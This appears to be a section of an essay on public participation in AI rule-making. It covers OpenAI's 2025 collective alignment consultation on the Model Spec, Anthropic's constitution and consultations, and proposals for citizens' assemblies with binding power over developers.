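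### The 2025 exercise

OpenAI then ran its own consultations on the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and suggested rules. OpenAI made some changes based directly on the early findings, but said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

The fullest account of OpenAI's method is *Collective alignment* (August 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own languages. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Every prompt came with three responses that OpenAI had generated to cover different opinions and one from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked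 the four responses, explained their choices, scored a list of criteria and added their own.

Participants did not review the Model Spec itself. To compare their preferences with it, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four responses according to the document's text. Participants agreed with this system, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

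The 80% figure needs careful interpretation because a random ranking would score 50% on average if OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of the four responses. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead. Having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec would help separate the two effects.

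Even a perfect measure of how often a company and the public agree would not show whether the public has any authority over the company's decisions. A company that followed public opinion only when it already agreed would also have acted in line with the public 80% of the time. The public's authority depends on what the company does in the other 20% of cases, where they disagree.

### From rankings to rules

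OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and tested each draft by running the ranker again. It kept the changes that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. One version examined conversations in large batches and another examined them one at a time, but their proposals were largely similar.

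In the other approach, a researcher read the participants' responses as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or were irrelevant to each change. The researcher could notice things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for instance, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a person can't read everything with many more participants.

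The automated test is somewhat circular. A new sentence passes if it makes one AI model's rankings resemble people's, but participants might still object to it. OpenAI did not show them the final proposals, which it lists as a limitation of the exercise. It also worries that the process may not seem legitimate because so many of its parts are automated and hard for people to interpret. The 2023 trials of democratic policy development, by contrast, ended with about 1,000 people voting on the finished text.

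OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It treated some as clarifications of existing principles and others as changes of principle. Reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks not visible in a single conversation.

One adopted change concerned political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, reproduces the wording. The old text allowed "general" persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or demographic group. The new text allows such content for a broad or unspecified audience, keeps the ban on exploitation, and adds that the rule applies whichever politician, party or campaign the content is about. This clarifies the old text, which did not specify whether "general" described the audience or the subject.

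OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people or groups, but the company refused because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI agreed to in principle but postponed until it had done more research and product work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same outcomes and notes that the provider, not the surveyed public, still makes the final decision.

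In both cases, participants wanted looser rules and OpenAI kept stricter ones. That is reassuring about safety, but it is a weak test of whether the company would accept a public decision it disliked. A harder test would be a popular restriction that cost the company money, such as a limit on how long teenagers can talk to a chatbot.

The exercise also focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI wrote that disagreements reveal conflicts between values that no single default can satisfy, and left them for future research, which might produce several defaults. Until then, the company keeps its existing wording wherever the public is divided. Mitchell Gordon, one of the project's four core contributors, had led the work on jury learning, which was designed for such disputes. Using it would have required OpenAI to state whose judgement should prevail.

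### Who writes the documents now

OpenAI employees still write and approve the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. It lists public feedback as one of four common reasons for an update, along with problems found internally, policy changes, and new products or capabilities. Many changes since 2024 have come from feedback forms, published criticism and organised public input.

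The results of the 2025 exercise reached the document that September, when OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed several improvements based on the collective alignment process. The same update created a new top level of authority, called Root, for rules that nobody can override in a conversation. OpenAI had said in August that public input was less likely to change rules near the top of the hierarchy. So participants have the least influence over the rules they can't override as users.

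The notes describe three further updates up to August 2026, covering mental health and emotional reliance, rules for users under 18, and guidance on false premises and the model's own limits. The notes do not link any of them to another collective alignment exercise.

Anthropic's process relies more heavily on a few named writers. *Claude's Constitution* lists Amanda Askell as the primary author, who wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith as the author of significant parts of many sections. Three other people made significant contributions, and several Claude models also contributed. The document is the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also sought comments from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models.

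The 2023 public constitution gave participants a small influence on Anthropic's products, but the company chose which principle to adopt. When Anthropic announced its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the Collective Constitutional AI research.

More recent consultation has covered a broader range of subjects and been less structured. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the talks "might inform" the constitution, its training and its choice of tests. It planned to meet legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

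In one of these talks, scholars of character formation described how a mentor can act as an external conscience. This led Anthropic's researchers to experiment with giving Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, though the researchers do not yet know whether the reminder or the pause caused the drop. The scholars influenced Anthropic's research, but they could not require the experiment or decide what followed from it.

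In its public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) says it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, far more people than any of the exercises on principles reached. Many said they wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers can guide a company's product plans, but they are very different from a vote on how a model should handle political persuasion.

The form of a document affects how easily the public can hold a company to it. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people and wants readers to be able to tell whether a given response breaks a rule. It argues that intelligence alone cannot settle conflicts between values, so a bare instruction to be "helpful and safe" would leave those choices to the model and give people nothing specific to debate. Askell and Carlsmith write mainly for Claude and generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They accept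 that rules are more transparent and make violations easier to identify, but argue that rules work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Even if they are right about how to train a model, a citizens' panel would find it harder to vote on a model's judgement than on a rule, and harder to check afterwards whether the company had respected the vote.

Anthropic set itself a target of 1 October 2026 for keeping the constitution up to date and systematically checking training data against it. Such checks can help make the model follow the constitution, regardless of who wrote it.

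### Fair procedure and borrowed legitimacy

Iason Gabriel contributed much to the philosophical case for involving the public, and his call for widely accepted principles also influenced the 2023 constitution experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that a developer that trains a model on its own moral beliefs imposes those beliefs on people who may reasonably reject them. He considers three ways to find fairer principles. One is to look for values that different traditions already share, such as support for human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. The third is to combine people's views through voting or another method from social choice theory.

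People who dislike the result of a fair procedure can still be persuaded to accept it, but only if the organiser can't discard results it dislikes. A lottery is unfair if the organiser may redraw until it approves of the winner, even if each draw is random. A developer that can ignore a public vote has a similar advantage over the other participants.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participation can do harm when organisations use it to make their decisions look legitimate without sharing any power. One better approach they describe is a Māori effort to build speech technology, in which the community collected recordings of its own language and kept control of the data. The community could refuse a company's request because it owned data the company needed, whereas survey participants have no such leverage once they have given their opinions.

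For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts to look for these problems inside companies. The interviewees generally thought participation would make AI more beneficial to society, but they described it as expensive and scattered across separate teams, and they saw little incentive for companies to be open about it. Groves and colleagues concluded that the resulting piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common this is. The research came before OpenAI's 2025 exercise, but that exercise also left all the decisions with the company.

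Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits of AI. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and calls for governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. OpenAI's exercise did best on transparency, because the company released its data and explained its main refusals. It was less representative, because the sample was varied but small and limited to people who read English. It did badly on accountability, because participants who disliked the outcome had nobody to appeal to.

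Defenders of consultation can reply that partial input is better than none. In 2023, the alternative to the public constitution was one written entirely by Anthropic's staff, not a binding referendum. The public constitution produced a model with less measured bias, and OpenAI's participants exposed wording that its staff had left ambiguous. Companies also learn to run these exercises by running them, and may be more willing to share power once they trust the process.

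Both sides can be right, because they are partly arguing about different claims. Public input may well improve a company's rules, as a good focus group improves a product, but that doesn't mean the public has authorised them. The two claims conflict in practice when a company cites a consultation to argue that governments or independent bodies should let it decide. Companies could avoid much of the criticism by saying plainly that they asked for advice.

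### Should developers keep a veto?

Developers have good reasons not to let a vote settle everything. OpenAI's participants judged one conversation at a time, which can't show the effects of scale. A persuasive message tailored to one undecided nurse may be harmless, while millions of such messages could distort an election. A developer may also know about weaknesses it can't safely publish, or know that a model often fails to recognise a user's intent. If a model harms somebody, the developer can't expect a court to excuse it because a sample of the public approved the rule. A majority might also vote for something that endangers a minority.

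It is difficult to keep a safety veto from being used for other reasons. OpenAI's reviewers considered deployment constraints and planned product changes as well as safety. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic's more specific guidelines may reflect commercial viability, legal constraints or the company's reputation. These are normal business concerns, but participants need to know which of them led the company to reject their proposal.

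A developer could limit its veto by defining the permitted grounds in advance and publishing its reasons each time it used the veto. An outside body, with access to confidential evidence where necessary, would then judge whether the reasons really concerned safety. It would probably accept OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content, but it would reject a refusal to limit teenagers' use if the reason was that limits would reduce revenue.

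### Control at each step

Whoever chooses the question, the participants or the wording can determine much of the result before anyone votes, so power doesn't rest only with those who make the final decision.

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Democratic policy development, 2023 | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Konya and colleagues | The developer |
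| Sample | The same two organisations, through a survey company | Konya and colleagues, through Prolific | Whoever built the dataset, then the developer, who sets the jury composition |
| Moderation and selection | The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements; votes and a cut-off set by the researchers selected the rest | Software ranked the answers, and the organisers chose among the clauses | The developer, who decides which comments go to the jury |
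| Drafting | Participants wrote most statements; researchers merged and reworded them | GPT-4, the organisers, experts and public comments | No text to draft; software predicts each juror's rating |
| Final decision | Anthropic | Participants approved the text, but no developer had to use it | The developer, who can change the jury or ignore it |

Of the three methods, Collective Constitutional AI gave participants the most control over wording, and democratic policy development gave them the most control over the finished document. The people whose labels train a jury learning system control neither unless the developer invites them to.

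In all three approaches, someone other than the participants chose the question. Participants could say how a model should behave, but they had no formal way to ask whether the company should release it. Devine and colleagues let participants set the agenda, but OpenAI had no obligation to take up the topics they chose.

Ovadya and colleagues (2025) rank such arrangements in their Democracy Levels framework by how much power an organisation has passed to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the organisation decides alone. Higher up, a public process informs its decisions, and higher still, the process makes decisions that the organisation must carry out. Near the top, the process also controls which questions it considers and how it operates.

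Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's 2025 exercise and democratic policy development, at least as the 2023 trials used it, inform a company's decisions. In those trials, the final vote gave participants authority over the text but not over any model. Jury learning ranks lowest when a developer alone picks the jury, even a very diverse one, because no public process has taken place. It could rank much higher if a forum's members elected a committee to set the jury composition and the operator promised to follow the verdicts.

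An arrangement's level therefore depends more on what is promised about the use of public input than on the method for collecting it. In 2023, Anthropic could have promised to adopt every principle whose support exceeded a published threshold, subject to a limited safety veto, without changing the software or the voting rule. It might have had good reasons not to make that promise for a first experiment that recruited people from a single country.

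### Citizens' assemblies with real power

Some recent proposals would give the public more than an advisory role. For example, Beltoft and colleagues' plan for national AI models would give a deliberative body authority over the text of a model's constitution.

Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, apply the idea to how fast a developer should build more powerful models in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that such statements are not enough, because each company and government fears that others will keep racing.

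They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two companies, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Slowing down is then the better choice only for a company that thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. Neither company has to be forced to slow down if each has good evidence that the other will.

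That evidence requires inspections and a witness all sides trust. Amodei and Altman have promised to let independent evaluators inspect their systems. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators the companies engage, using thresholds the companies define, will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

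The argument depends heavily on whether a company prefers a shared slowdown to winning the race. If it values winning at 5 and a shared slowdown at 4, it will race even when it is certain that its rival has slowed down. A trusted witness would then expose the company's conduct but could not change it, so somebody would need the power to penalize the company. An assembly that is independent of governments has no police or courts of its own. To bind a developer, it would need a law, a contract or a change to the company's charter.

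Assemblies are also slow. OpenAI updated the Model Spec four times between September 2025 and August 2026, and an assembly could hardly approve every revision. It would be better suited to a few lasting questions, such as which rules users may never override, what grounds a developer may give for a veto, and what evidence a company must produce before releasing a more powerful model. Staff could still write the detailed guidance within the assembly's decisions. The assembly would need the right to reconvene if staff departed from them, and enough access to the company's records to tell whether they had.
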